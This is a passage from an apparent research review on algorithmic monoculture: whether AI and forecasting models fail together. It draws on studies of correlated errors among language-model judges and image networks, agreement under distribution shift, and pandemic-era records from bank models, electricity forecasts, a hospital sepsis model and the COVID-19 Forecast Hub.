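The main challenge to this research is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that the amount of monoculture found depends on two choices, the null model and the set of AI models tested. Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan both helped start this research. Garg worked on the study of 349 models, and Raghavan proved with Jon Kleinberg that firms can lose by sharing a hiring algorithm.

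Earlier null models mostly allowed for how accurate each model is but not for how hard each question is. Jo and colleagues added difficulty with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model j gets question i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how strongly the result depends on ability. Φ turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(−1) is 0.16, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is 0.98. Unlike Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, this formula lets the probability vary with the model's ability.

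For example, suppose two separately trained models both have θ = 1, and a = 1 for every question. Half the questions are easy, with d = 1, and half are hard, with d = −2. Each model gets 98 percent of the easy questions right and 16 percent of the hard ones, or 57 percent overall. Both are wrong on 35 percent of the questions, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent across all questions. Their errors have a correlation of 0.68, which disappears when the easy and hard questions are analyzed separately.

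The values of a, θ and d are unknown, so the researchers estimated them from the models' answers. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated across models. They also treated every answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty, which accounts for tempting wrong answers such as "Sydney" as well as hard questions.

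They applied this to nearly the same data as the study of 349 models. The HELM models looked strongly correlated when the null model included only accuracy. Adding difficulty removed most of the correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs. The correlations on the Hugging Face data also shrank, though some structure remained. These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Goel and colleagues that difficulty is not a significant part of the explanation. However, whether models are more alike on hard questions than on easy ones is a different question from whether they look alike because some questions are harder than others.

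### How a uniform group hides its uniformity

The HELM result does not show that the models are independent, because the method has the opposite weakness and can understate their similarity. It estimates how hard each question is from the same models it is testing. If it were applied to ten identical copies of one model, all ten would be right or all ten would be wrong on every question. The method would then classify each question as either trivial or nearly impossible, and would detect no similarity between the models.

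Jo and colleagues showed that how correlated models appear can depend on which other models are included in the analysis. They studied 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and these should have been very alike. When the researchers analysed only the forests, the correlation between them looked like noise. The forests' similarity began to appear when the researchers added logistic regressions and neural networks, which revealed that many cases were hard for the forests but not for the other models. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM did not seem correlated when analysed alone, but they did once the researchers added models from other companies.

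Bank supervisors risk mistaking a gap in lenders' training data for a real difficulty in assessing some applicants. Ten lenders' models might all misjudge people on temporary layoff because their training records cover the same calm years. If a supervisor can compare only those ten models, such applicants will seem inherently hard to assess. To find the problem, the supervisor would need at least one system trained on different data.

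No amount of data from the same models can settle the matter, because a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of answers. Jo and colleagues prove that, for every possible pattern, some set of hidden properties of the questions makes the models' answers independent. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand what should count as difficulty, and say why. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable null models on a varied set of AI models and looking for other evidence when the results differ.

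On the Hugging Face data, they found such evidence. When they modeled ability in two dimensions instead of one, the models fell into two groups. The groups were explained by who had built the models and which family they belonged to, not by accuracy or skill in particular subjects. They concluded that some monoculture exists there. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models err independently or are too alike for the method to detect that they don't.

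A smaller study, Ali (2026), *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also found little shared structure. It tested 24 models for groups of questions that they tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on one small model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every arrangement, a marginal excess of shared structure remained, mainly due to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Some of the agreement between models on multiple-choice tests may therefore come from how they guess, and that part would not carry over to a lender's decisions.

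### Measurements on 2026 models

Models have improved greatly since the 2025 studies, but the dispute over difficulty continues. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two answers. The table gives results for two sets of answer pairs, one on general tasks and one on safety.

| | General tasks | Safety |
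|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 400 | 300 |
| Average accuracy | 92% | 71% |
| Average error correlation | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Chance that a second judge is wrong if the first is | 64% | 72% |
| Compared with its usual error rate | 7.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Effective number of independent judges, out of three | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The correlations are almost equal. The lower ratio on safety mostly reflects the judges' higher error rate there, not greater independence.

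When the researchers added three of Google's Gemini models, errors on the general tasks were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between the strong judges and five older, smaller models was much lower, at 0.07. Models with such different error rates cannot reach a correlation much above 0.5, but 0.07 is well below that limit.

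Hossain and colleagues then allowed for difficulty in two ways. When they used the small models to decide which pairs were hard, the average correlation between the six strong judges hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. When they used the other strong judges, it fell to 0.28. This is the problem Jo and colleagues describe. Perhaps some questions are hard for strong models in particular and only other strong models can be used to identify them, or perhaps strong models share blind spots, which this method counts as difficulty. The 0.28 also isn't a safe minimum for excess similarity, because four peers give only a rough measure of difficulty, and some of the remaining correlation may still come from it.

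Uncertainty alone does not seem to explain the shared mistakes. On 14 of the 400 general pairs, at least five of the six strong judges chose the worse answer. If the judges had been guessing on hard pairs, this would have happened on about one guessed pair in nine, so 14 cases would require roughly 128 guessed pairs. Guessing on that many pairs would have produced about 384 individual mistakes, but the judges made only about 264 in total. Either something drew the judges to the same wrong answer or the official answer was wrong. The small models chose wrongly on these 14 pairs 44 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

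Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers after adjusting for how tempting those answers are. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, on ten sets of questions, five times each. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. After this adjustment, agreement on wrong answers still averaged about 0.14 on a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum, so tempting answers don't explain all of the agreement. Hard questions might explain more of it, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate and so adjusts less well for difficulty than for tempting answers.

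Their study also tested whether models that write similarly make more of the same mistakes. The researchers measured similarity by how much one model's ordinary text helps to compress another's, after adjusting for how often each character occurs. Shared wrong answers averaged 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar text and 0.09 among the fifth of pairs with the least similar text. The link appeared on all ten sets of questions, even though the text came from unrelated prompts. Some of the excess therefore seems to come from how the models work, rather than only from their facing the same hard questions.

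### Why the cause still matters

If all ten lenders refuse a creditworthy borrower, she goes without a loan, whether their models are too alike or her case is hard for any model. Counting joint failures directly shows how often this happens and requires no null model. By this measure, the results are fairly bad. The best AI judges of 2026 are wrong on few pairs, but when one is wrong on a general task, a judge from another company is also wrong 64 percent of the time.

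The right remedy depends on the cause. If the lenders refuse her because their models have the same quirks, it would help if some of them changed supplier or trained on different records. If they refuse her because her restaurant has been open for only two years, a new supplier's model will have the same trouble. It would help more to ask for her recent card payments, offer a smaller loan at first, or have an experienced officer visit the restaurant. A supervisor who blames similar models when the case is hard to judge could force ten lenders to pay for ten different models without helping her. A supervisor who makes the opposite mistake would accept as unavoidable a failure that one differently trained model could have caught.

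In practice the two causes overlap, because how hard a case is depends on what the person or model judging it has learned. People on temporary layoff may be hard to judge for every model trained on the calm decade, but fairly easy for a loan officer who worked through an earlier wave of layoffs. Lenders could therefore take cases that several of their models got wrong and give them to people and to models that use different data or methods. If any of these do well, the lenders can add what their own models were missing. If they all fail, the lenders need better information about the applicants.

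## Whether models agree more or less when the data change

In a shock, lenders' models must assess applicants unlike those in their records. The experiments on underspecification showed that copies of one model that behave alike on familiar data often diverge on unfamiliar data. Models usually agree less when the data change, but less agreement doesn't mean that separately built models protect borrowers better.

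### Less agreement and more joint failure

In an example with invented numbers, two lenders' models each approve or refuse the same 1,000 applicants. Then the mix of applicants changes, and the models judge 1,000 new ones.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 920 | 590 |
| Only the first right | 30 | 130 |
| Only the second right | 30 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 150 |
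| Agreement | 94% | 74% |
| Chance that the second is wrong if the first is | 40% | 54% |
| Error consistency | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The models now disagree about 260 applicants instead of 60, but they are also wrong together about 150 instead of 20.

The bottom row uses a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from the social sciences to compare networks with people. The measure has the same form as the similarity score of Goel and colleagues, but it counts only whether each model is right or wrong. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is then

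c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With o as the observed agreement, error consistency is

κ = (o − c) / (1 − c)

A κ of one means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. Before the shift, the agreement expected by chance, c, is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ is (0.94 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.37. It hardly changes after the shift. The models disagree more because each has become less accurate, but they are about as alike as before.

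### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured agreement between hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 tests, most of which involved sorting images. For each pair of networks, they counted how often the two gave the same answer on ordinary images and on shifted ones, such as the same kinds of image with artificial fog. On most tests the pairs lay very close to a line:

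Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on ordinary data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the function that turned numbers into probabilities in the formula for question difficulty. The accuracies of single networks followed almost the same line. In the fog test, a was 0.870 and b was −0.239 for agreement, and they were 0.834 and −0.228 for accuracy. With these values, a pair that agreed on 95 percent of ordinary images would agree on about 88 percent of foggy ones, and a network that was right on 95 percent of ordinary images would be right on about 87 percent of foggy ones.

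These lines imply that joint failures increase. For example, two networks that are each right on 95 percent of ordinary images, and agree on 95 percent, can both be wrong on at most 5 percent. In fog, each is wrong on about 12.6 percent, and they disagree on about 11.7 percent. The networks disagree whenever only one is wrong, and their error rates are equal, so each is wrong alone on at most half of that 11.7 percent. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 6.8 percent of the foggy images.

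Pairs of models with different architectures lay on the same line as pairs with similar ones. A lender that chose an unusual network design might disagree with its rivals more often in normal conditions, but a shift of this kind would not make them disagree more than the line predicts.

The pattern did not hold on two of the eight shifts that the paper presents in most detail. R² for agreement, which is 1 for a perfect line, was at least 0.97 on the other six, but 0.42 for photographs from wildlife cameras and 0.23 for images of cancer tissue. Accuracy was also hard to predict on these two, and networks that did equally well on ordinary tissue images could do very differently on the shifted ones. Agreement and accuracy followed the same line only for neural networks, not for random forests, logistic regressions and other methods that a lender might well use.

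*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the finding to adapted foundation models, including the language models OPT and GPT2. The lines matched best when the adapted copies differed in the random starting values of their final layer.

Unlike accuracy, agreement between models can be measured without knowing the right answers. Baek and colleagues used agreement to estimate accuracy on shifted data, usually to within about two percentage points where the pattern held and about five where it did not. A supervisor could compare ten models' decisions on this week's loan applicants without waiting months to see who defaults.

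### Better models fail where worse ones fail

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, had already offered an explanation for the linear trend in accuracies. They measured how often the worse of two models is right while the better one is wrong. Among 66 image classifiers, this happened on less than 9 percent of images for every pair, and on less than 5 percent for three-quarters of pairs.

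For example, suppose one model is right 70 percent of the time and another is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, only the weaker model would be right in 14 percent of cases, and both would be wrong in 6 percent. If the 14 percent is instead 5 percent, both are wrong in 15 percent of cases, and the weaker model fails in three quarters of the cases where the stronger one fails.

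Mania and Sra proved that if better models succeed wherever worse ones do, and the shift is not too large, the models' accuracies after the shift, plotted against their accuracies before it, must lie close to a line. Their limit on the size of the shift applies only to cases that some models get right and others get wrong, not to cases that all the models get right or all get wrong. Suppose a pandemic moved 30 percent of all cases from the group that every model gets right to the group that every model gets wrong. Each model would lose 30 points of accuracy, so the plotted accuracies would still form a perfect line despite the large joint failure.

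*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a simpler mechanism that can also produce the line. The paper treats a test as a mixture of easy and hard cases and assumes that the shift changes only their proportions. This is close to the earlier example in which hard loan applications rose from 1 percent to 50 percent.

Neither account explains why models are so alike. Mania and Sra didn't know whether the cause was the data, the type of model or something else. CLIP, one exception they discussed, learned from 400 million captioned images, while the usual training set has about one million. It did better on a new set of photographs than the line predicted, and they guessed that its mistakes differed from other models'. Several other models with larger training sets showed no such gain, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole reason.

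### Networks compared with people

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image networks with ten people on sorting distorted pictures into sixteen categories. On line drawings, two networks with quite different designs had an error consistency of 0.79, the highest in the study.

Another test gave each object the texture of a different one, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counted the shape as the right answer. People mostly went by shape and were right 78 percent of the time on average. The networks mostly went by texture, and none was right more than 27 percent of the time. The researchers looked closely at two networks, one standard and one modelled on the brain. Error consistency between the two networks was 0.71, compared with 0.33 between people and about 0.07 between either network and a person.

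Combining these figures with the accuracies gives a rough estimate that the two networks were both wrong on about 78 percent of the images, while two people were both wrong on about 11 percent. When one network was wrong, the other was right only about 5 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

This is evidence that AI failures would be worse than people's, though it comes from one task with old networks. The task also suited people, since shape counted as correct. The networks' shared tendency seems to have come partly from their training images. Among networks trained on pictures with altered textures, the one that relied most on shape had an error consistency with people of about 0.20.

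People's error consistency can rise and then fall as a distortion becomes more severe. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. With some types, error consistency rose slightly at moderate levels because people were failing on the same images. At the most extreme levels it collapsed because people were guessing. Two people who guess among sixteen categories have an error consistency of zero, even though they are both wrong on 88 percent of images. Xu and colleagues compared people with one another and with models, so whether pairs of models show the same pattern remains open.

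### Whether the members of an ensemble disagree usefully

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are averaged. Many researchers expected ensembles to be especially valuable under distribution shift, because the members would disagree more about unusual inputs and their errors would cancel. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of four or five image networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

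The networks disagreed more on shifted images. But when ordinary and shifted images left the individual networks equally unsure, the disagreement was nearly the same. It rose mostly because the shifted data contained more images that each network was unsure about.

Averaging still improved the predictions. It reduced squared error by the variance between the members, which corresponds to the scattered error in the earlier formula for pooled forecasts. However, the ensembles' accuracy on ordinary images predicted their accuracy on shifted images almost exactly, as it did for single networks. Abe and colleagues then built ensembles from four networks chosen at random from a varied collection, so that the members could have different designs. These ensembles showed no extra robustness either.

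In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks performed about as well as a single larger network, both on ordinary images and on a shifted set. The ensemble and the larger network also outperformed a single small network on mostly the same images. The networks in the ensemble had all learned from the same images, much as the ten lenders' models learned from the same calm years, so pooling the lenders' forecasts in a shock should help about as much as using one better model.

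### Newer models and a real break

Tests from 2025 and 2026 use models closer to what a lender or forecaster might buy, but most measure each model's accuracy separately. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined models that make predictions from tables, the usual form of loan records. All of them did worse when the data shifted, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.060, and performance on ordinary data still predicted performance on shifted data. That fits the pattern in image networks, but it doesn't show whether the models made the same mistakes.

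Forecasting models can be an exception. *TS-Fault* (2026) corrupted the structure of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as daily sales, and tested 21 forecasting models. Three of these were foundation models trained on large collections of other series. They were among the best on clean data, with average squared errors between 0.5 and 0.7, but had the three worst results on corrupted data, with averages between 153 and 166. The paper suggests that training had suited all three to smooth, regular series, which helped on clean data but hurt once the series were corrupted. If so, separate developers had built models with the same weakness, though errors of similar size don't show that the models were wrong in the same direction.

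*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) is one of two studies that used the pandemic as a real example of a break in the data. The models it tested all got worse at the same time, but by different amounts. Errors doubled in some cases, and the foundation models Chronos and Moirai held up better than TimeGPT-1.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine foundation models with eight conventional ones at predicting how much the prices of 50 assets would fluctuate. The models' ranking was mostly the same before and after 1 March 2020, but their losses were more dispersed in the later period. That period runs to January 2026, so the 2020 crisis is only a small part of it. Over the whole sample, the errors of the best foundation model and a leading conventional one had a correlation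 of 0.97 to 0.98. Both errors are measured against the same unpredictable outcome, which alone can produce much of the correlation, as with the forecasting questions. The paper doesn't report the correlation separately for each period.

Published work on language models doesn't seem to include even this kind of split. Spiro calculated the correlations over all the forecasting questions together. The most direct evidence on pooled errors during a shock comes from epidemic forecasting. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that averaging 28 COVID-19 models reduced error by 34 percent, whereas the reduction would have been 97 percent if the models had been independent and unbiased.

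Testing today's models on past crises is also difficult because their training data may include those crises. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding that, of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series foundation models, only about 6 percent were absent from every model's training data. A model trained on data from March 2020 may perform well when tested on that period and still fail in the next shock.

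### Which shifts produce shared errors

The kind of shift seems to matter more than its size. The swapped-texture case fits the earlier argument that models share errors when a shift breaks a relationship they have all learned. If a shift mainly adds more hard cases of a familiar kind, agreement falls along with accuracy, and joint failures rise even though the models are no more alike than before.

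The tissue images suggest that a second model is more useful when the training data don't determine how to treat the new cases, because the models then make different errors. Models also make different errors when the inputs contain almost no useful information, but then the second model's answer is just another guess.

Laboratory shifts mostly don't change the right answer. For example, a photo of a cat should still be labeled "cat" after fog is added. But in 2020 the right answer changed for many borrowers. Suppose that, for the two models in the table before the shift, 200 of the 920 applicants whom both had judged correctly now behave in the opposite way. The models make the same decisions as before, so they still agree on 94 percent of applicants, and a supervisor who monitored only agreement would notice nothing. But the number of applicants both models get wrong grows from 20 to 220,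 and their error consistency rises from 0.37 to 0.84.

Laboratory tests also tend to score a model only once. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of time-series foundation models, proposes measuring how many time steps a model needs after a sudden change before its error returns to the earlier level. For ten lenders, the spread of these recovery times would matter as well as the average. If one model recovers in a month and the rest take a year, borrowers have one lender that can judge them properly during the eleven months before the others recover.

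## What happened to deployed models in the 2020 pandemic and later shocks

Unlike most laboratory tests, the 2020 pandemic changed both the inputs and the right answers within a few weeks for models that organisations around the world were already using. It is the closest thing to a natural experiment on shared shocks, because it changed conditions much as an experimenter would, though nobody planned it. A good record of joint failure in 2020 would show whether different people built the models, whether the models erred in the same direction, how large the errors were and how long they lasted, but few records show all of this.

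### Banks' models

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) reports that around 35 percent, or about nine banks, saw a negative effect on their models' performance. Only 26 banks took part, but they held around 88 percent of UK bank assets. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, thought the likely cause was large movements in economic variables, such as rising unemployment and postponed mortgage payments. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too, which fits the argument that AI may be no worse in a shock than what it replaces.

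The survey distinguished only between small and large effects. It didn't record whether the banks' models had predicted too many defaults or too few, or how long recalibration took, so it shows at most that some models failed at the same time. It also covered every use of machine learning, including checks for money laundering, so some of the nine banks may not have meant credit models. We can't count the other 17 as successes either, because many borrowers had postponed their payments by August, and a bank might not have known yet that its model's predictions for them were wrong.

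During the pandemic, the UK government guaranteed lenders against all losses on one kind of emergency business loan and let businesses borrow without a credit check, so even a badly broken model could not wrongly refuse a sound business one of these loans. The pandemic also led smaller banks to buy more data, infrastructure and ready-made models from outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warned that banks sharing a supplier's model could end up herding. Lenders' models may therefore be less separate after a shock than they were before it.

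### Electricity forecasts

Electricity forecasts are easier to assess, because grid operators publish them and actual demand is known within a day. Demand fell when lockdowns closed offices and factories. Buechler, Powell and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Power and the Pandemic* that demand across 53 countries and regions was as much as 10 percent lower in April 2020 than it would otherwise have been. The drop varied widely by place. At their lowest points, demand was down by 26 percent on average in Italy and India, but by only 2 percent in a group that included Scandinavia and Australia.

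Operators in different countries can err in the same direction even when they make their forecasts separately. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compared published day-ahead forecasts for April 2020 with those for April 2019. California's forecasts went from 1.28 percent too high to 5.39 percent too high. Germany's went from 3.51 percent too low to 2.49 percent too high, which was a smaller error but a shift in the same direction as California's.

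The errors were mostly modest. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the average size of day-ahead errors in all seven US wholesale electricity markets. The table gives percentages for 2020, with 2019 in brackets. The July figures cover the first half of the month.

| | California | Midcontinent | New York | Average of all seven |
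|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.4 (2.7) | 2.9 (1.6) | 2.3 (2.8) | 3.0 (2.6) |
| April | 3.9 (2.8) | 3.0 (1.3) | 2.7 (3.1) | 3.1 (2.6) |
| May | 6.0 (2.7) | 1.7 (1.3) | 2.0 (3.2) | 3.1 (2.4) |
| June | 4.3 (4.1) | 2.4 (1.8) | 2.4 (3.1) | 2.8 (2.8) |
| July | 3.9 (3.1) | 1.7 (1.6) | 2.0 (2.8) | 2.4 (2.6) |

Six of the seven markets had larger errors in April 2020 than a year earlier, but the average error rose by only half a percentage point and was back to its 2019 level by June. New York, which had one of the worst early outbreaks, had smaller errors than in 2019 in every month. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) instead finds that New York's errors grew after the pandemic began and then shrank again. The results differ partly because this paper also compares the errors with those of January 2020, and 2019 is a poor baseline if that year was unusual.

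Forecasts were much worse in Italy, where the grid operator's average error during the pandemic was roughly four times its normal level, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021). Demand fell further in Italy than almost anywhere else, so the size of the shock probably explains much of the difference between countries.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), written by researchers at EDF, the country's main electricity supplier, tested how well forecasting models recovered. The standard model predicted demand from the calendar, the temperature and demand on earlier days. Its average error was 1.4 percent before the lockdown, 4.8 percent in the first month and 3.1 percent in the next seven weeks. A version that updated itself quickly from new data had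 an error of 2.7 percent in the first month and 1.6 percent in the next seven weeks, when it was nearly back to normal. All the versions initially predicted too much demand, but this is weak evidence about whether separately built systems fail together, because one team built them all and most shared the same core.

Obst and colleagues then combined the models and added one that treated every day as a Saturday, since weekday demand in lockdown looked much like Saturday demand. In the first month, this model was the least accurate on its own, with an error of 6.1 percent. But it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so adding it cut the combined error from 3.0 to 2.5 percent. It no longer helped in the following weeks. A model that errs in the opposite direction can therefore offset a shared error, but it is hard to know that direction in advance, and Obst and colleagues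 had already seen lockdown demand when they added theirs.

They also tried learning from Italy, where the lockdown began a week earlier than in France. Applying the Italian changes to the French model cut its typical error over the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But this method helps only while the two places respond alike. Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April this model's error was about twice that of the ordinary one.

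A model that adapts to a shock can also fail when the shock ends. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports a later test of forecasts up to a year ahead in France and Germany. Some of the models had adjusted to the low demand of spring 2020 as if it were permanent, so their forecasts stayed too low for much of the following year. If ten lenders retrained their models on the unusual repayment records of 2020, those models could all make the same kind of mistake once the relief measures expired.

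Recovery took one to three months in the French experiment and the US markets, which is probably close to the fastest that can be expected. A grid operator learns the error of a day-ahead forecast within a day, and many load models take recent demand as an input, so part of the correction is automatic. Lenders wait months to see who defaults, so they would probably take longer.

### One sepsis model in 24 hospitals

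Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use software to warn staff which patients may be developing it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a model from the medical-records company Epic at hospitals in four health systems. The hospitals all used the same model, so the study tests how one supplier's product behaves in many places during a shock, but it can't show whether separately built models would have behaved alike.

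The model flagged 9 percent of patients per day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case in each hospital system, and 21 percent three weeks after. Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. With the same number of alerts, the 35 percent fall in patients would have raised the share flagged to about 14 percent. But alerts also rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Two weeks later they had reached 1,504 a day and had not started to fall, so the study gives no recovery time.

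Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate. Many of the extra ones may have been right, since COVID-19 patients were often gravely ill. But even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses complained that there were too many. The alerts interrupted staff many times a day, so the problem became obvious sooner than a bad loan decision would. If the model had instead failed to flag sick patients, staff might have taken much longer to notice.

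Results differed between hospitals even though they used the same model. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, but the pattern varied among the smaller ones. The shock brought different patients to different hospitals.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The best record of separately built models in a shock comes from forecasts of the pandemic. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected teams' weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. More than 90 teams contributed 110 models and could use any data or code, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The Hub stored each forecast before anyone knew the outcome, so a team could not quietly withdraw a bad one.

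Because the disease was new, teams built or refitted these models after the shock had begun. Unlike the ten lenders, they weren't relying on models trained only on data from normal times. The test was how well the models performed when conditions changed again, as each wave of infection began, peaked and receded.

The teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths worked separately, but many of their models used similar inputs and assumptions. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 26 models that forecast deaths over 79 weeks, along with a combined forecast and a simple baseline. Twenty-four of the 26 used reported case numbers as an input. Only seven assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period, although such changes helped determine when a wave turned.

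The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range around that number based on past changes. The researchers compared it with the models using a score that penalises a forecast for giving too wide a range and for missing the outcome. Seventeen of the 26 models beat the baseline. Cases were harder to forecast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that only seven of 22 sets of forecasts beat the baseline at state level.

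Deaths are easier to forecast than cases, partly because reported cases rise a few weeks before deaths do, while cases have no such reliable early signal. Forecasters could use similar methods and computers for both tasks, so the difference suggests that better information may sometimes help more than another model.

### How often the forecasts missed together

Forecasting models' errors were partly shared. Models of deaths generally predicted too few while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Case forecasts followed the same pattern, and most teams' forecasts were still too low when a wave peaked.

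The teams also gave ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time. For deaths, a typical model's range contained it about 78 percent of the time, and three models' ranges contained it less than half the time. For cases, the ranges contained the outcome less than 50 percent of the time as infections grew in the winter of 2020 and in the later Delta and Omicron waves. Nearly all teams' ranges contained it most often in the quiet periods between waves, so an official who judged the ranges by those periods would have trusted them too much as the next wave began.

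Both evaluations report coverage one model at a time, but the Hub's method of combining case forecasts also gives some information about joint misses. The Hub set the top of the combined range at the median of the tops of all the models' ranges, and the bottom at the median of the bottoms. So whenever actual cases fell above or below the combined range, at least half the models had missed in the same direction.

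In November 2020, the models' combined range for the next week's COVID-19 cases contained the outcome in fewer than half of the states and territories, so in most places at least half of the models had missed on the same side. If twenty models each had an independent 15 percent chance of setting their range too low, at least ten would do so together only about once in 4,000 forecasts. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the combined forecast missed in most locations at every horizon from one to four weeks. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month because of repeated failures during surges.

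The baseline did better than most teams while cases were rising or falling, even though it always predicted no change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider prediction ranges. Overconfidence was therefore a shared error, separate from the teams' tendency to predict too few or too many cases. A lender could guard against the same error without knowing which way its model is wrong, such as by making smaller loans while conditions are changing quickly.

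Teams elsewhere had similar trouble. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluated thirteen teams during the second wave of autumn 2020 and found that they were generally overconfident and that their case forecasts beat a simple baseline only over short periods. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the combined forecasts from 2020 to 2022 were too low as waves began and too high at the peaks. In the examples it gives, the peaks still fell within the stated ranges, so forecasts can share an error without understating their uncertainty.

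The pattern continued after the emergency. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers US forecasts of flu admissions, for which teams had little comparable past data. Almost all the models were overconfident. From October 2022 to January 2023, as admissions climbed and peaked, only one model's 95 percent ranges contained the outcome more than 80 percent of the time, and its name indicates that it relied on human judgment. This is weak evidence for keeping people involved, since it comes from one model in one season.

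### What combining the forecasts achieved

Combining the death forecasts worked fairly well. The combined forecast had the best overall score, 39 percent better than the baseline's, and it beat the baseline in every state. It was rarely the best forecast for a particular week and place, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. The best single model scored almost as well, 37 percent better than the baseline. But nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be, so an official choosing one model would have taken a considerable risk.

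Combining forecasts helped less during the deadly winter wave, when accuracy mattered most. The combined four-week forecasts were at their worst for early December 2020, and 15 of 26 other models did better that week. Combining models helps less, and can do harm, when most of them are wrong together, as Eckhardt and Lee's algebra implies for majority votes. The few models that were right had little influence on the combined forecast.

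The correlation between the models' errors explains most of the overall benefit. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* reports an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of the Hub's case models from July 2020 to December 2022. With that correlation, 28 models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. In predicting deaths, the median model's average error was 0.87 times the baseline's. Averaging divides a typical error by the square root of the effective number of independent models, so the combined forecast should have had an error of about

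0.87 / √1.63 ≈ 0.68

times the baseline's. The actual figure was 0.66. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation applies a correlation for cases to forecasts of deaths and assumes that the models were unbiased and equally good. With independent errors, the result would have been 0.87/√28, or about 0.16.

The paper overstates how much combining 28 independent models would reduce the typical error. It gives a reduction of 97 percent because it divides the typical error by 28. Independence divides the variance by 28, so the typical error should be divided by the square root of 28, which gives a reduction of about 82 percent in the paper's example. Combining the actual forecasts still fell far short of that, but the gap is smaller than the paper suggests.

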